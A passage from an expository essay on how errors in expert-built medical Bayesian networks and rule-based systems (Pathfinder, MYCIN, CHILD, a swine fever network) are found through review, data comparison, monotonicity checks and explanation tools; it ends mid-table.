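A program can also check the small diagrams against one another. Suppose the diagram for strep throat and viral sore throat implies that fever and a generally ill appearance are related in patients with strep, while the diagram for strep throat and glandular fever implies that they are not. Both diagrams cover patients with strep, so at least one is wrong. Heckerman gives an algorithm that finds such contradictions, though it cannot determine which diagram to change.

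Merging also produces independences that the expert never considered. If two findings never appear in the same small diagram, and no chain of arrows connects them, the merged network treats them as independent given the disease. Heckerman proved that, under certain conditions, these independences follow from the expert's own statements. Pathfinder violated one of the conditions because some of its findings ruled diseases out completely. Nathwani therefore had to judge whether he believed many of the merged network's independences, which took more than eight hours and which he called "quite painful". Heckerman concedes that this check is not an adequate solution in general, because an expert who finds it hard to draw a network for a whole subject should not have to validate one.

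The review was also weak because Nathwani was checking his own diagram. Heckerman and colleagues report that four pathologists, including Nathwani, had met several times and agreed on Pathfinder's diseases, findings and possible values. But the arrows came from Nathwani, and the earlier agreement doesn't show that the other three would have drawn the same ones.

Measuring agreement on arrows would take some care. Suppose two experts each draw 25 arrows among 20 variables, with 15 arrows in common. They agree on 170 of the 190 pairs of variables, or 89 per cent, but share only 15 of the 35 arrows that either drew. The percentage is high mainly because both experts left most pairs unconnected.

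Pathfinder's builders deliberately left out some arrows to simplify the network. Pathologists record six types of cell as percentages of all the cells in a section, so a high percentage of one type limits the percentages of the others. Representing this fully would have taken an arrow between every two types, 15 in all. Heckerman and Nathwani instead left the six unconnected and added a variable called TOTAL 100%, which excludes combinations that cannot add up to 100. A reviewer cannot tell from a missing arrow alone whether the builders judged two cell types unrelated, left the arrow out for simplicity or forgot it.

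### Readable rules with hidden reasons

William Clancey found a similar problem in MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that recommended antibiotics. MYCIN used about 400 if-then rules rather than a Bayesian network. Anyone could read the rules in English, and numbers gave the strength of each conclusion. Clancey built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach medical students from these rules, and discovered that reading them was not enough to understand them.

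One rule tells the program not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule omits this reason, as Clancey (1983) notes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. Doctors who know the reason also know when to break the rule, for instance if the infection might kill the child. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls knowing what all the words in the rule meant but not why it was correct.

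Other rules did not show why each condition was included. According to one, the bacterium diplococcus may be the cause if the infection is meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Only alcoholism is specific evidence for diplococcus, though the rule lists all five conditions in the same way. The age condition keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The first three control when the program considers the rule, so that it determines the type of infection before looking for the organism.

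A different rule does treat age as evidence, linking ages 15 to 55 to another bacterium, Neisseria. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, reproduces a session in which a student suggested Neisseria and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for Neisseria. The student's reasoning was sound and agreed with the rule, but MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions, and nothing marked age as the condition that mattered.

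The order of MYCIN's questions was misleading too. The program tried the rules for a given question in the order people had entered them, so a student looking for medical logic in the sequence would often have found none.

Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, and their paper *NEOMYCIN* describes how they separated the kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules had mixed together. The new program has a family tree of diseases, rules linking causes to effects, and separate rules for everyday facts such as the one about children and alcohol. Its diagnostic strategy is also separate and mentions no particular disease. Under one strategy rule, for example, if two candidate diseases develop differently, the program should ask a question that distinguishes them. The full text of the old rules was not enough to sort them into these categories, so the team also needed many hours with the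 people who had written them.

This work is good evidence that people can read an explicit model without understanding it. It is weaker evidence about finding errors, because Clancey's aims were to teach students and make the program easier to modify. He did not compare how many mistakes doctors caught in the two systems. MYCIN had also done well in formal evaluations, so its tangled rules could still produce good advice.

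A Bayesian network avoids the problem with order, because its final answer is the same whatever order the doctor enters the findings in, but it doesn't supply the missing reasons. An arrow from age to an infection doesn't show whether the reason is biology or crowded student housing, and the absence of an arrow gives a reviewer even less to go on. By 1993 Clancey had concluded that whether a notation is a "glass box" depends on how the design fits the practices of the people who use it. If so, a pathologist who had worked with Nathwani might follow Pathfinder's diagram easily, while an equally good pathologist from another hospital might need its builders to explain it.

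## Checking the probabilities

A diagram with the right variables and arrows still needs probabilities in its tables. The Leeds group that built the system for acute abdominal pain tested how well doctors could supply them. In *Computer-assisted diagnosis of abdominal pain using estimates provided by clinicians* (1972), Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues had the system diagnose the same 472 patients twice, once with probabilities counted from the records of 600 patients and once with estimates from six clinicians. Hasman reports that the system did significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates, and that the group concluded that builders still needed large surveys of patients.

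This counted against using physicians' estimates in place of patient data. Gustafson, Edwards and colleagues had proposed doing so three years earlier in *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis* (1969), because they attributed the limited impact of computer diagnosis largely to a shortage of usable data. Many model builders still have to rely on experts' estimates because, as Renooij points out in an overview of elicitation, experts are often the only available source of probabilities.

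The clinicians' estimates did worse than counts from 600 patients, even though those counts were rough. If the system's seven conditions had been equally common, each would have had about 86 patients, and a symptom seen in 30 per cent of the patients with one condition could have had a true frequency anywhere from about 20 to 40 per cent.

The Leeds experiment tested how well doctors could supply probabilities. Reviewing them is easier in one respect, because recognizing that 0.9 is absurd takes less knowledge than supplying the correct figure. But a surgeon who believes that half of all patients with appendicitis have a certain symptom will approve a table that gives 0.5, whatever the true frequency is. If the six clinicians had reviewed their own tables, they would have had little reason to object.

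Doctors also differ widely when they estimate how likely a disease is in a particular patient. Dolan, Bordley and Mushlin (1986) asked 104 clinicians for seven such estimates, based on written case summaries. The narrowest range of answers ran from 2 to 82 per cent. Suppose that patient then had a test result five times as likely with the disease as without it. The lowest estimate should rise to 9 per cent and the highest to 96 per cent.

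*Estimating disease likelihood*, a commentary on a later survey, reports that only slightly more than half the clinicians came within 20 percentage points of the "correct" probability for angina and for stroke. Fewer than one in ten did for a blood clot in a deep vein. Most guessed too high. The commentary adds that each "correct" figure was an average from a range of observed frequencies, all of which would probably have led to the same treatment. The survey, *Generating pre-test probabilities*, notes that earlier studies also mostly found poor accuracy.

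These studies are only indirect evidence about the tables in a network. The clinicians estimated the probability that a patient had a disease, which a network calculates. Apart from the priors, the tables in a diagnostic network mostly contain the probability of a finding in patients who have the disease.

### Agreement on order and on size

The Utrecht researchers who built the swine fever network took all its probabilities, more than 1,100, from a single Dutch expert, but they wanted vets across Europe to use it. *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts*, by van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, describes how the researchers put some of the same questions to 38 pig experts in six other countries. The table gives the results for six of the probabilities. Its first four rows concern pigs in the early stages of swine fever.

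| Sign and circumstances | Dutch expert | Range elsewhere | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear marks, no other infection | 0.29 | 0.15–0.95 | 0.58 |
| Tear marks, intestinal infection | 0.29 | 0.15–0.85 | 0.56 |
| Tear marks, respiratory infection | 0.66 | 0.10–1.00 | 0.67 |
| Tear marks, both infections | 0.66 | 0.20–1.00 | 0.72 |
| Snivelling, upper airway infected | 0.20 | 0.26–1.00 | 0.74 |
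| Snivelling, upper airway not infected | 0.01 | 0.05–0.96 | 0.30 |

For snivelling, every expert elsewhere gave a higher figure than the Dutch expert, both with and without an infected airway. But the experts agreed much more about which probabilities should be larger. The researchers expected tear marks to become more likely, or at least no less likely, going down the first four rows. Of the 29 experts who gave all four numbers, 18 followed this order. For snivelling, 28 out of 29 gave the higher number to pigs with an infected airway. The tear-mark result is more impressive, because four different numbers chosen at random would be in the right order only about 4 per cent of the time, while two would be in the right order half the time.

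Van der Gaag and colleagues conclude that qualitative judgements are more robust than numbers. They recommend that experts agree on an order first and then estimate the probabilities in that order. This would help a reviewer spot a reversed pair of numbers, but very different estimates can share the same order. Suppose one pig in ten has an infected upper airway. If a vet sees a pig snivelling, the probability of infection rises to 69 per cent on the Dutch expert's figures but only 22 per cent on the average figures from elsewhere, although snivelling is more likely in infected pigs than in uninfected ones on both sets of figures.

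Some of the disagreement may have come from misunderstood questions. Experts from one country gave an average of 0.21 for tear marks in pigs with no other infection, while three other countries had averages of 0.70 or more. The experts in the first country said that they had no swine fever there and found the questions hard. A sound recording of their meeting also suggested that a moderator had mistranslated the questions, and the experts may have estimated the probability of not seeing the sign. If so, their estimate for seeing it would be 0.79, in line with the other three countries. Someone who saw only the 0.21 in a table could not know about the experts' difficulty or the possible mistranslation.

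Doctors who worked on QMR (Quick Medical Reference), the large system for general medicine, faced a similar problem with disease profiles, which list the findings associated with a disease and rate how strongly each is connected to it. QMR's developers treated a new profile as preliminary until experts had reviewed it. In *Medical Knowledge Base Acquisition*, Giuse, Bankowitz and colleagues (1989) analysed how ten recent profiles changed during this review.

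*Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction* examined how much a disease profile depends on its author. Seven specialists in internal medicine independently profiled one disease, an abscess around the kidney, using the same 109 articles. All seven chose the same finding about 79 times as often as they would have by chance. This strong agreement concerns which findings to list, not the numbers attached to them. Findings that occur in the largest share of patients were the most likely to appear on all seven lists, which suggests that the doctors differed mainly over less common signs.

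In 1995, five physicians updated existing QMR profiles and changed 16 per cent of the entries. This suggests that later experts can find much to change in a profile that an earlier expert approved. The figure is not an error rate, however, because medical knowledge had advanced and the five could have made mistakes themselves.

### Pathfinder's numbers on real cases

The most detailed account of errors in the probabilities comes from Pathfinder, the program for lymph node diseases. Heckerman and Nathwani compared Pathfinder 1, which treated all findings as independent given the disease, with Pathfinder 2, which used the network they had built from small diagrams. Pathfinder 2's tables contained 74,854 probabilities, of which Nathwani supplied 13,736. He could group diseases in which a finding was equally common and give one set of figures for the whole group, and the program derived the rest.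 The network took about 85 hours to build. Nathwani spent 39 of these on the probabilities, or about ten seconds on each one he supplied.

The test used 53 cases that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani, so the cases were probably harder than average. A pathologist who had recently trained with him examined the slides and entered what she saw. Nathwani then looked at her findings and the probabilities that each version assigned to the possible diseases. He did not know which version was which, and scored each set of probabilities from 0 to 10 for how accurately it reflected his own beliefs. Pathfinder 1 averaged 7.99 and Pathfinder 2 8.94, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

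Heckerman and Nathwani then investigated every case where the two scores differed by more than 1.5 points. Pathfinder 2 did better in 12 of these and Pathfinder 1 in three. In some of the 12, the difference had more than one cause.

| Better version | Cause of the difference | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder 2 | Estimates improved because they took another finding into account | 5 |
| Pathfinder 2 | Grouping diseases improved the estimates | 4 |
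| Pathfinder 2 | The patient had findings that depended on each other | 3 |
| Pathfinder 2 | The expert had learned more since Pathfinder 1 | 2 |
| Pathfinder 2 | The network divided a disease into subtypes | 1 |
| Pathfinder 2 | Different estimates, for unknown reasons | 2 |
| Pathfinder 1 | The builders had failed to keep the tables consistent | 1 |
| Pathfinder 1 | Different estimates, for unknown reasons | 2 |

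The most common cause was an indirect benefit of the arrows. For Pathfinder 1, Nathwani had to judge how often the large lymphoid cells in each disease have cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus) of a particular colour. The colour depends on the kind of cell, so he had to average over the kinds in his head. To take invented figures, if 70 per cent of patients have a kind whose cytoplasm is blue nine times out of ten, and the rest have a kind whose cytoplasm is blue two times out of ten, the right answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Few people could do that reliably in ten seconds. For Pathfinder 2, he gave the separate figures and the program averaged them.

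An earlier evaluation, in 1988, had revealed one of the errors. Pathfinder 1 had performed poorly in many cases because of its probabilities for clusters of epithelioid histiocytes, a type of immune cell. Nathwani had said that pathologists never see these clusters in most of the diseases. But while evaluating the system, he saw small numbers of them where he had not expected any. Over the following year he paid close attention to the clusters in his daily work, and he gave better-informed probabilities for Pathfinder 2.

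Anyone could have read the original figures, but Nathwani would have had no reason to question them, because they matched what he believed. Another pathologist might have objected, but only after noticing the clusters. Nathwani changed his mind only after seeing real slides. Once he knew about the mistake, the explicit model made it easy to find the figures that needed changing.

Medical knowledge would not have helped much in finding the consistency error. Heckerman and Nathwani give the example of cat scratch disease, an infection for which the probability that necrosis was absent was zero in Pathfinder. Another variable, karyorrhexis (the breaking up of cell nuclei), depends on whether there is necrosis. Because of the zero, Nathwani could leave out the karyorrhexis figures for cat scratch disease without necrosis. If he later changed the zero to 0.02, the model would need those figures,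 but the software would not remind him to fill them in.

The builders knew about the danger and checked the relevant probability whenever they were in doubt. They still made several such errors late in the project, while revising the tables in response to testing, and one of these errors lowered Pathfinder 2's score in the test. Because the tables were explicit, a program could have found every gap of this kind by looking for possible combinations that had no figures, and nobody would have needed to understand lymph nodes to run it.

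Nathwani's scores are a limited measure of accuracy, because he had also supplied the probabilities. If he was wrong about how common a finding is, he and the model could agree on a wrong diagnosis. Heckerman and Nathwani had considered using the patient's true disease as the standard instead. But in a separate study, the non-expert's mistakes in recognising findings had been large enough to hide any difference between the two versions. Letting experts enter the findings did not solve this, because experts usually recognise the disease at once and then report mostly the findings that confirm it. Both versions then do well. An expert who reviews a model by writing up familiar cases could easily miss errors for the same reason.

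They also estimated how much the remaining errors would matter to a patient. Nathwani imagined having each disease and receiving each wrong diagnosis, and stated what risk of immediate death he would accept to be healthy again. On this scale, the errors in Pathfinder 1 were as bad for the average patient as a 340-in-a-million chance of death, compared with 16 in a million for Pathfinder 2. Most of the difference came from a few patients. Pathfinder 1 led to the same diagnosis as Nathwani's own probabilities in 47 of the 53 cases, and Pathfinder 2 did so in 50.

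### Why a false zero is so damaging

Nathwani's "never" could do more harm than most wrong numbers. Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, and the odds are even at first. Other findings then favour A by 1,000 to 1. Finally, the pathologist sees a cluster of cells that occurs in half of all patients with B. If the table for A gives the cluster a probability of 0.01, the odds in favour of A become

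1,000 × 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 20 to 1,

and the probability of A is about 95 per cent. With 0.02 in the table, it would be about 98 per cent. With 0, the probability of A is zero, and no later finding can raise it, because any number multiplied by zero is still zero.

A doctor may feel that probabilities of 0 and 0.01 are practically the same, and often cannot tell them apart from personal experience. If 3 per cent of patients with a disease have a finding, a pathologist who has seen 100 of these patients has about a 5 per cent chance of never having come across it. For a rare disease, even a leading expert may have seen far fewer than 100.

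Each false zero affects only the few patients who have the unexpected finding, but a large network can contain many false zeros. If a disease had false zeros for 20 independent findings, each present in 1 per cent of patients with the disease, the network would wrongly rule out the disease in about 18 per cent of them.

Some findings do exclude a disease, so builders can't ban zeros from the tables. But a program can list every zero, and a reviewer can ask the expert whether each one means "impossible" or "I have never seen it". This takes much less time than reviewing all the probabilities. The small neural network for breathlessness has no such entries to ask about. Its output formula never returns exactly zero, but it can return a number so close to zero that a doctor would ignore the disease.

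### Comparing an expert's numbers with patients

The team that built CHILD, the network for Great Ormond Street hospital, had already changed some of its numbers after running textbook cases. Spiegelhalter and colleagues then compared the expert's figures with the records of 168 babies whom other hospitals had referred to the hospital in 1988 and 1989. The records contained the diagnosis and what doctors had reported by telephone, but not internal variables such as the blood flow to the lungs, so the team could directly check only 21 of the network's 114 probability distributions.

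The expert had given a range with each probability, and the team converted these ranges into imaginary past patients. For example, the expert thought 70 per cent of babies with lung disease would be sick, with a range of 50 to 90 per cent. The team treated this as if the expert had seen 4.25 babies with lung disease, 3 of them sick. Of the 16 babies with lung disease in the records, only 6 were sick. Adding the real babies to the imaginary ones gives 9 sick out of 20.25, so the estimate falls from about 70 per cent to 44 per cent. A narrower range counts as more imaginary patients, so it takes more real ones to change the estimate.

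The team checked the expert's figures by comparing their predictions with those from a neutral starting point, which made every answer equally likely and counted as only one past patient. The neutral figures predicted the records better in 3 of the 21 comparisons, including the one for lung disease.

A figure could pass this test and still be wrong. The expert's figures implied that about 6 of the 31 babies who had been short of oxygen at birth would have persistent foetal circulation, in which the blood keeps to its route from before birth, but 19 did. The figures also implied about 8 cases of another heart defect, tetralogy of Fallot, but there was only one. These figures still did slightly better than the neutral ones, because the expert had given such wide ranges that the distribution carried only as much weight as about four patients, and real cases soon outweighed it. The same figures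 with narrower ranges would have done worse.

The team also tested CHILD on the records with the expert's probabilities fixed. They compared it with a cruder network that treated all findings as independent given the disease but updated its probabilities after each baby. The cruder network predicted the records less well at first, but better after about 52 babies. CHILD did best of all when it too could learn from the records. The expert's arrows were evidently valuable, but some of the probabilities needed correcting.

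A mismatch between the expert's probabilities and the records may result from how the babies were selected. Great Ormond Street saw only babies whom other doctors had referred, and those doctors may have been more likely to refer some conditions, or some sick babies, than others. The expert's probabilities could therefore have been accurate for babies in general but not for those who arrived at the hospital. Whatever the cause of the mismatch, the probabilities would need changing for a system used there.

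### Which errors change the answer

Some researchers would reply that most errors in the probabilities do little harm. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues tested this in *The Sensitivity of Belief Networks to Imprecise Probabilities* (1996), using parts of the large network for liver and bile-duct disease. They added random noise to the probabilities and measured the average probability the network then gave to the diseases that patients actually had. Even large amounts of noise had only a small effect. In a companion paper, they suggested that this is partly because a network's answers are often already close to 0 or 1, where noise does not move them far.

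This is good evidence that builders don't need to argue over whether a probability is 0.7 or 0.75, but it is less reassuring about the mistakes experts actually make. For much of their noise, the researchers in effect multiplied the odds by a random factor. A factor of 3 turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.75 and 0.01 into about 0.03, but no such factor can give a possible event a probability of zero.

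Random errors also tend to cancel out, while an expert's errors may all be in the same direction. Suppose a diagnosis depends on ten findings, and the table misstates how strongly each one favours the disease by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are random, their combined effect is typically a factor of about 3.6, which could lower a true probability of 80 per cent to roughly 53 per cent. If every error counts against the disease, the combined factor is about 58, and the network would give roughly 6 per cent for the same patient. In the Leeds experiment, which used real clinicians' mistakes rather than random noise, the system got significantly worse.

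In *Impact of Precision of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy of Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Oniśko and Druzdzel (2013) rounded the probabilities in seven medical networks to coarser and coarser scales. The rounding made very little difference to diagnostic accuracy as long as it did not produce zeros, which supports checking zeros before anything else. They assumed that the original probabilities were correct, so they tested how precise the probabilities have to be, not how often experts get one badly wrong.

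A builder can use sensitivity analysis on the remaining numbers, changing one probability at a time to see how much the answer changes. Coupé and colleagues recommend it to help with elicitation, because experts are often reluctant to give so many probabilities when they doubt they can be accurate. The expert can start with rough figures and then spend time on those that affect the result.

In the breathlessness network, a breathless patient has a 0.27 probability of pneumonia. Raising the strength of pneumonia as a cause from 0.8 to 0.9 raises this only to 0.29. Raising the leak instead by the same amount, from 0.05 to 0.15, lowers the probability to 0.17. A reviewer with time to check only one of these numbers should therefore choose the leak. A chest physician would find the leak harder to judge, though, because it covers every cause of breathlessness that the diagram leaves out.

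## Checking how the parts behave together

Every answer from a Bayesian network depends on several tables at once, so it can be wrong even if a reviewer would accept each variable, arrow and number. An invented network for sick pigs shows how this can happen. It has two diseases, swine fever and an ordinary intestinal infection, and two signs, diarrhoea and malaise (the pig looks generally ill). Each disease can cause both signs. The priors are 0.01 for swine fever and 0.10 for the intestinal infection, and the tables follow the noisy-OR rule with these numbers:

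| | Malaise | Diarrhoea |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of swine fever | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Strength of intestinal infection | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Leak | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A vet could read all of this and find nothing to object to. The network then gives the following answers.

| Malaise | Diarrhoea | Probability of swine fever |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.0007 |
| no | yes | 0.005 |
| yes | no | 0.18 |
| yes | yes | 0.047 |

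Diarrhoea makes swine fever more likely in a pig without malaise, but in a pig with malaise it lowers the probability of swine fever from 0.18 to 0.047. This is explaining away, because diarrhoea is evidence of the intestinal infection, which also accounts for the malaise. Among pigs with malaise, 40 per cent of those with swine fever also have diarrhoea, compared with 75 per cent of those without it, and neither percentage appears in any table. Diarrhoea would stop counting against swine fever in these pigs only if the strength of 0.3 rose above about 0.71. That threshold depends on the other numbers in the network, so a vet who looked at the 0.3 by itself would have no reason to question it.

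The drop may be correct, and a vet should accept it if the numbers are right and the causes act independently. But if vets know from experience that malaise with diarrhoea is a warning of swine fever, something in the network is wrong, and they would discover this only by comparing the results for the two pigs. A real network has too many combinations of signs to compare by hand, but a computer can compare them if someone specifies which results to treat as suspicious.

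### What monotonicity requires

Monotonicity is a natural choice, since doctors usually expect a worse sign to make a disease more likely, or at least no less likely. Van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders (2004), in *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks*, define it precisely. They put the values of each sign in order, from the healthiest to the worst. One set of findings, e, is at or below another, e′, if no sign is worse in e than in e′. For a disease that is either present or absent, the network is monotone if

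P(disease | e) ≤ P(disease | e′) whenever e is at or below e′.

The definition applies only to findings that can be ordered. A pig with only malaise and a pig with only diarrhoea each have a sign that the other lacks, so either may have the higher probability.

If a disease has several stages, the probability that the patient is at or below any given stage must not rise when a sign gets worse. A network can meet this requirement and still look wrong. In an example from the paper, the probabilities of three stages are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 before a sign gets worse, and 0, 0.55 and 0.45 afterwards. The later stages have correctly become more likely overall, but the most likely stage has dropped from the third to the second. A doctor who is shown only the program's top answer would see a less severe diagnosis after the sign got worse.

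Conversely, if a worse sign lowers the probability of a disease from 0.4 to 0.1, the most likely answer stays "absent", and the same doctor would notice nothing. Reviewers therefore have to decide before running the check whether they care about the probabilities or only the top answer.

### Four suspicious pairs of pigs

The Utrecht researchers applied this definition to their network for classical swine fever. *Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks with Domain Experts* (van der Gaag, Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen, 2008) describes a version with 42 variables and more than 2,400 probabilities. The version that the researchers compared with the views of 38 other pig experts had less than half as many probabilities. Two experts from the Dutch institute for animal disease control supplied the arrows and probabilities over 12 interviews. Both attended every interview, and they always reached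 consensus.

During the interviews, the experts volunteered remarks about how signs affect the diagnosis, for example that bleeding in the skin always makes swine fever more likely. The researchers did not take these remarks on trust, because the network might not behave as the experts had described, and an expert's "always" might have exceptions the expert hadn't thought of.

The researchers tested five signs together: diarrhoea, an unsteady gait, fever, malaise and pinpoint bleeding in the skin. They kept all other findings at the values for a healthy suckling piglet. Each sign can be present or absent, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations. The researchers arranged these in a lattice, a diagram with no signs at the bottom and all five at the top, where 80 lines join the pairs of combinations that differ by a single sign. A computer has to compare only the two ends of each line, because if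 adding one sign never lowers the probability, adding several can't lower it either.

The computer calculated the probability that the virus was in the pig's blood for each of the 32 combinations of signs. In most of the 80 pairs that differed by one sign, adding that sign raised the probability, as expected. For instance, adding fever to diarrhoea and skin bleeding raised it from 0.001 to 0.017. Adding diarrhoea lowered the probability in the four pairs where the pig already had both malaise and an unsteady gait. The largest fall was from 0.017 to 0.014, when the pig had no other signs.

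In the network, diarrhoea counted as weak evidence against swine fever in pigs for which the experts' remarks implied the opposite. The difference was only three pigs in a thousand, which would hardly change what a vet does on a farm, and anyone who ran only one of the two cases would probably have accepted the answer.

The researchers then showed the four pairs to two independent vets. The vets saw a card listing each pig's signs, but no probabilities, and had to choose which pig in each pair was more likely to have the virus. Working separately, both confidently chose the pig with diarrhoea every time. They explained that diarrhoea together with an unsteady gait points particularly to swine fever, and they could not think of another disease within the network's scope that was more likely to cause both signs.

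The vets were thus good judges of a problem that the computer had found. Two experts had reviewed the whole network in 12 interviews and agreed on all of it, but the fault was still there. The computer also reduced the vets' work from 80 comparisons to four.

The vets' four unanimous answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the four pairs share one pattern and so probably reflect one fault. Each pair also compared a pig with the same pig showing one more sign, so a vet who simply picked the sicker pig would have given the same answers. The researchers cite evidence that people tend to assume that more of one thing means more of another. Including some pairs in which an extra sign should lower the probability would have made the test harder. However, the vets gave a specific medical reason for their answers, which makes it less likely that they were relying on the assumption that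 more signs mean a higher probability.

Both also knew that the habit can mislead. They said that diagnosis of infectious animal diseases is not monotone in general, and easily thought of exceptions. A computer therefore can't treat every violation of monotonicity as an error, and someone who knows the disease has to decide which violations matter.

The study also did not trace the four violations to a particular table or arrow. Van der Gaag and colleagues hoped to develop a way of finding which parts of a network to change. This is hard, probably because different changes can fix the same problem. In the invented pig network, raising the strength of 0.3, lowering the prior for the intestinal infection or adding an arrow between the signs could each remove the drop.

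### How the work grows

If each of n signs can be present or absent, there are n × 2^(n−1) pairs to compare, because each sign can be added to any combination of the others. Five signs give 80 pairs, ten give 5,120, and twenty give 10,485,760. The vets would have needed days to judge the pairs for ten signs and could never have finished the pairs for twenty.

One of the vets thought six signs would be enough, because a pig with more than six would be dead. Six signs give only 192 pairs, but somebody has to choose the six and decide what to assume about everything else. The 80 pairs in the study covered only piglets that were otherwise healthy, so the check could have missed a violation that arises only in pigs with, say, a respiratory infection.

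Researchers are unlikely to find a shortcut that works for every network. Van der Gaag and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network is monotone is coNP^PP-complete, which means the problem combines two difficulties. The coNP part is that a computer may have to search an exponentially large number of pairs for a counterexample. The PP part is that checking even one pair requires calculating probabilities, which can take extremely long in a densely connected network. Because the problem is complete, it is as hard as any other in its class, so a method that was fast on all networks would also give fast solutions to a huge range of problems for which nobody has found one.

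The search stays hard even in a polytree, a network with at most one route between any two variables, where probabilities are usually quick to calculate. These results describe the worst case, so a particular medical network may still be easy to check. *Provisional Propagation for Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks* (2014) presents an algorithm that may make the check practical for a range of real networks. It also warns that careful engineering doesn't prevent violations, which is consistent with the pig example.

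A check that takes less work uses only the direction of each influence. The program marks an arrow with a plus if higher values of one variable always make higher values of the other more likely, a minus if they always make them less likely, and a question mark if the direction varies. It multiplies the marks along each route from a sign to the disease and then combines the routes. Two plus routes combine to a plus, but a plus route and a minus route combine to a question mark.

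Van der Gaag and colleagues tried this on a network that determines the stage of a patient's oesophageal cancer, which they had built with specialists from the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The specialists' knowledge implied that the network should be monotone for 21 of its 23 test results. The program confirmed this for 19 of them. It could not decide about the other two, but the researchers looked more closely and found that both violated monotonicity.

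On the records of 156 patients, the network gave the right stage about 85 per cent of the time, but it consistently got one class of patients wrong. The check later found violations that explained this error. If the builders had run the check first, they could have found the fault without any patient records.

It seems safer to treat a pass as a first screen than as the guarantee the paper presents, because the program checks the signs separately. The invented pig network would pass because all its arrows are positive and the drop appears only in pigs that have malaise.

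### Turning a network into something easier to check

Other researchers have turned networks into forms that general-purpose software can search for cases that break a rule. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) expresses a network as a logical formula. For example, as a bank customer's credit score rises, the loan decision should change from refusal to approval only once. The program compares three copies of the model with rising scores and looks for a customer who would be refused at the middle score but approved at both the lower and the higher one. Such a customer would give a loan officer a specific case to judge. But because the method checks only decisions, it would miss a fall in probability from 0.017 to 0.014 unless the threshold for acting lay between the two.

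*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) compiles a network's yes-or-no decisions into a diagram that a computer can analyse directly. The invented pig network is small enough to compile by hand. Suppose a vet sends samples to a laboratory whenever the probability of swine fever is above 0.10. The network then reduces to the rule "send samples if the pig has malaise and no diarrhoea". Many vets would question that rule immediately, although they might have approved every number behind it. With a threshold of 0.04, the rule becomes "send samples if the pig has malaise", which hides the odd effect of diarrhoea. A reviewer could therefore approve a compiled model and miss a fault that would matter if the threshold changed.

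*BayesL* (2025) offers a formal language in which a reviewer can ask many kinds of questions about a network, and a program that computes the answers. The paper demonstrates it on standard networks, including one that diagnoses printing problems in Windows 95 and MUNIN, a large network for diseases of the nerves and muscles. The experiments show what the language can express and how quickly the program responds.

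These three papers are about making checks possible, and they don't test whether a doctor using such a program would find errors. The swine fever study comes much closer to testing that. Each check also needs a subject expert to say what the answers should look like. The Dutch pig experts did this without being asked, but a builder whose experts don't do this has nothing for the computer to check.

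### Explanations for the people who build a network

A program can also explain what is in a network or how it reached an answer, and leave people to notice what looks wrong. Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, describe several uses for these explanations. If the network gets a test case wrong, an explanation helps its builders locate the faulty piece. If it gets the case right, they can check whether the reasoning was sound, since bad reasoning can reach the right answer by accident. Once doctors are using the system, explanations help convince them that its results are correct. This last purpose conflicts with the others, because a convincing explanation could also persuade people of a wrong answer.

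The best evidence that explanations expose errors comes from Elvira, a program for building networks developed by several Spanish universities. It colours each arrow according to the numbers in the tables. An arrow is red if higher values of the cause make higher values of the effect more likely, blue if they make them less likely, and purple if the direction varies. Luque and Díez, in *Decision analysis with influence diagrams using Elvira's explanation facilities*, report that the colours revealed some cases where the probabilities contradicted what the experts had said about the relationship. For example, if a doctor has said that a disease makes a positive test more likely but the arrow is blue, either the doctor or the table is wrong.

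These were real errors, and the explicit tables made the check possible. But the colours show only whether each part matches its expert's view, and all four arrows in the invented pig network would be red.

Luque and Díez also describe an expert who questioned why a model recommended against a certain medical test. The model was an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with decisions and the value of their outcomes added. The team tried to look at what would happen after a positive result, but Elvira would not accept a test result for a patient when the model advised against testing. They changed the program so that a user could overrule the advice. They then found that even after a positive result, the probability of the disease stayed below the level at which treatment was worthwhile. The result could not affect the treatment, so there was no point in testing. The explanation settled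 the matter in the model's favour, much as Henrion's plant pathologist came to accept the apple network's conclusion about fungicide.

Lacave and Díez also mention using Elvira to debug HEPAR II, a network for liver disease. In *Knowledge Acquisition in PROSTANET* (2003), they report that its explanations helped them decide the structure of Prostanet, a network for prostate cancer, and obtain and refine a urologist's probability estimates. Refining an estimate doesn't necessarily mean correcting a mistake, so Prostanet is weaker evidence than the contradictions that the colours exposed. In all these projects, the people reading the explanations were building the network. They knew its history and were looking for faults.

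### Explanations for everyone else

*An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) tested explanations on 13 people who only used the network, six doctors training in anaesthesia and seven final-year medical students. The network, ALARM, has 37 variables and interprets readings from monitors during surgery. A program called INSITE explained the network's conclusions by showing which findings supported them, which conflicted with them, and which chains of arrows linked the findings to the conclusions.

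Each participant diagnosed ten cases, first alone and then with ALARM's help. For half of the cases, they could also ask INSITE for explanations. This gave 65 case readings with explanations available and 65 without.

| What happened in the reading | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The participant added a wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
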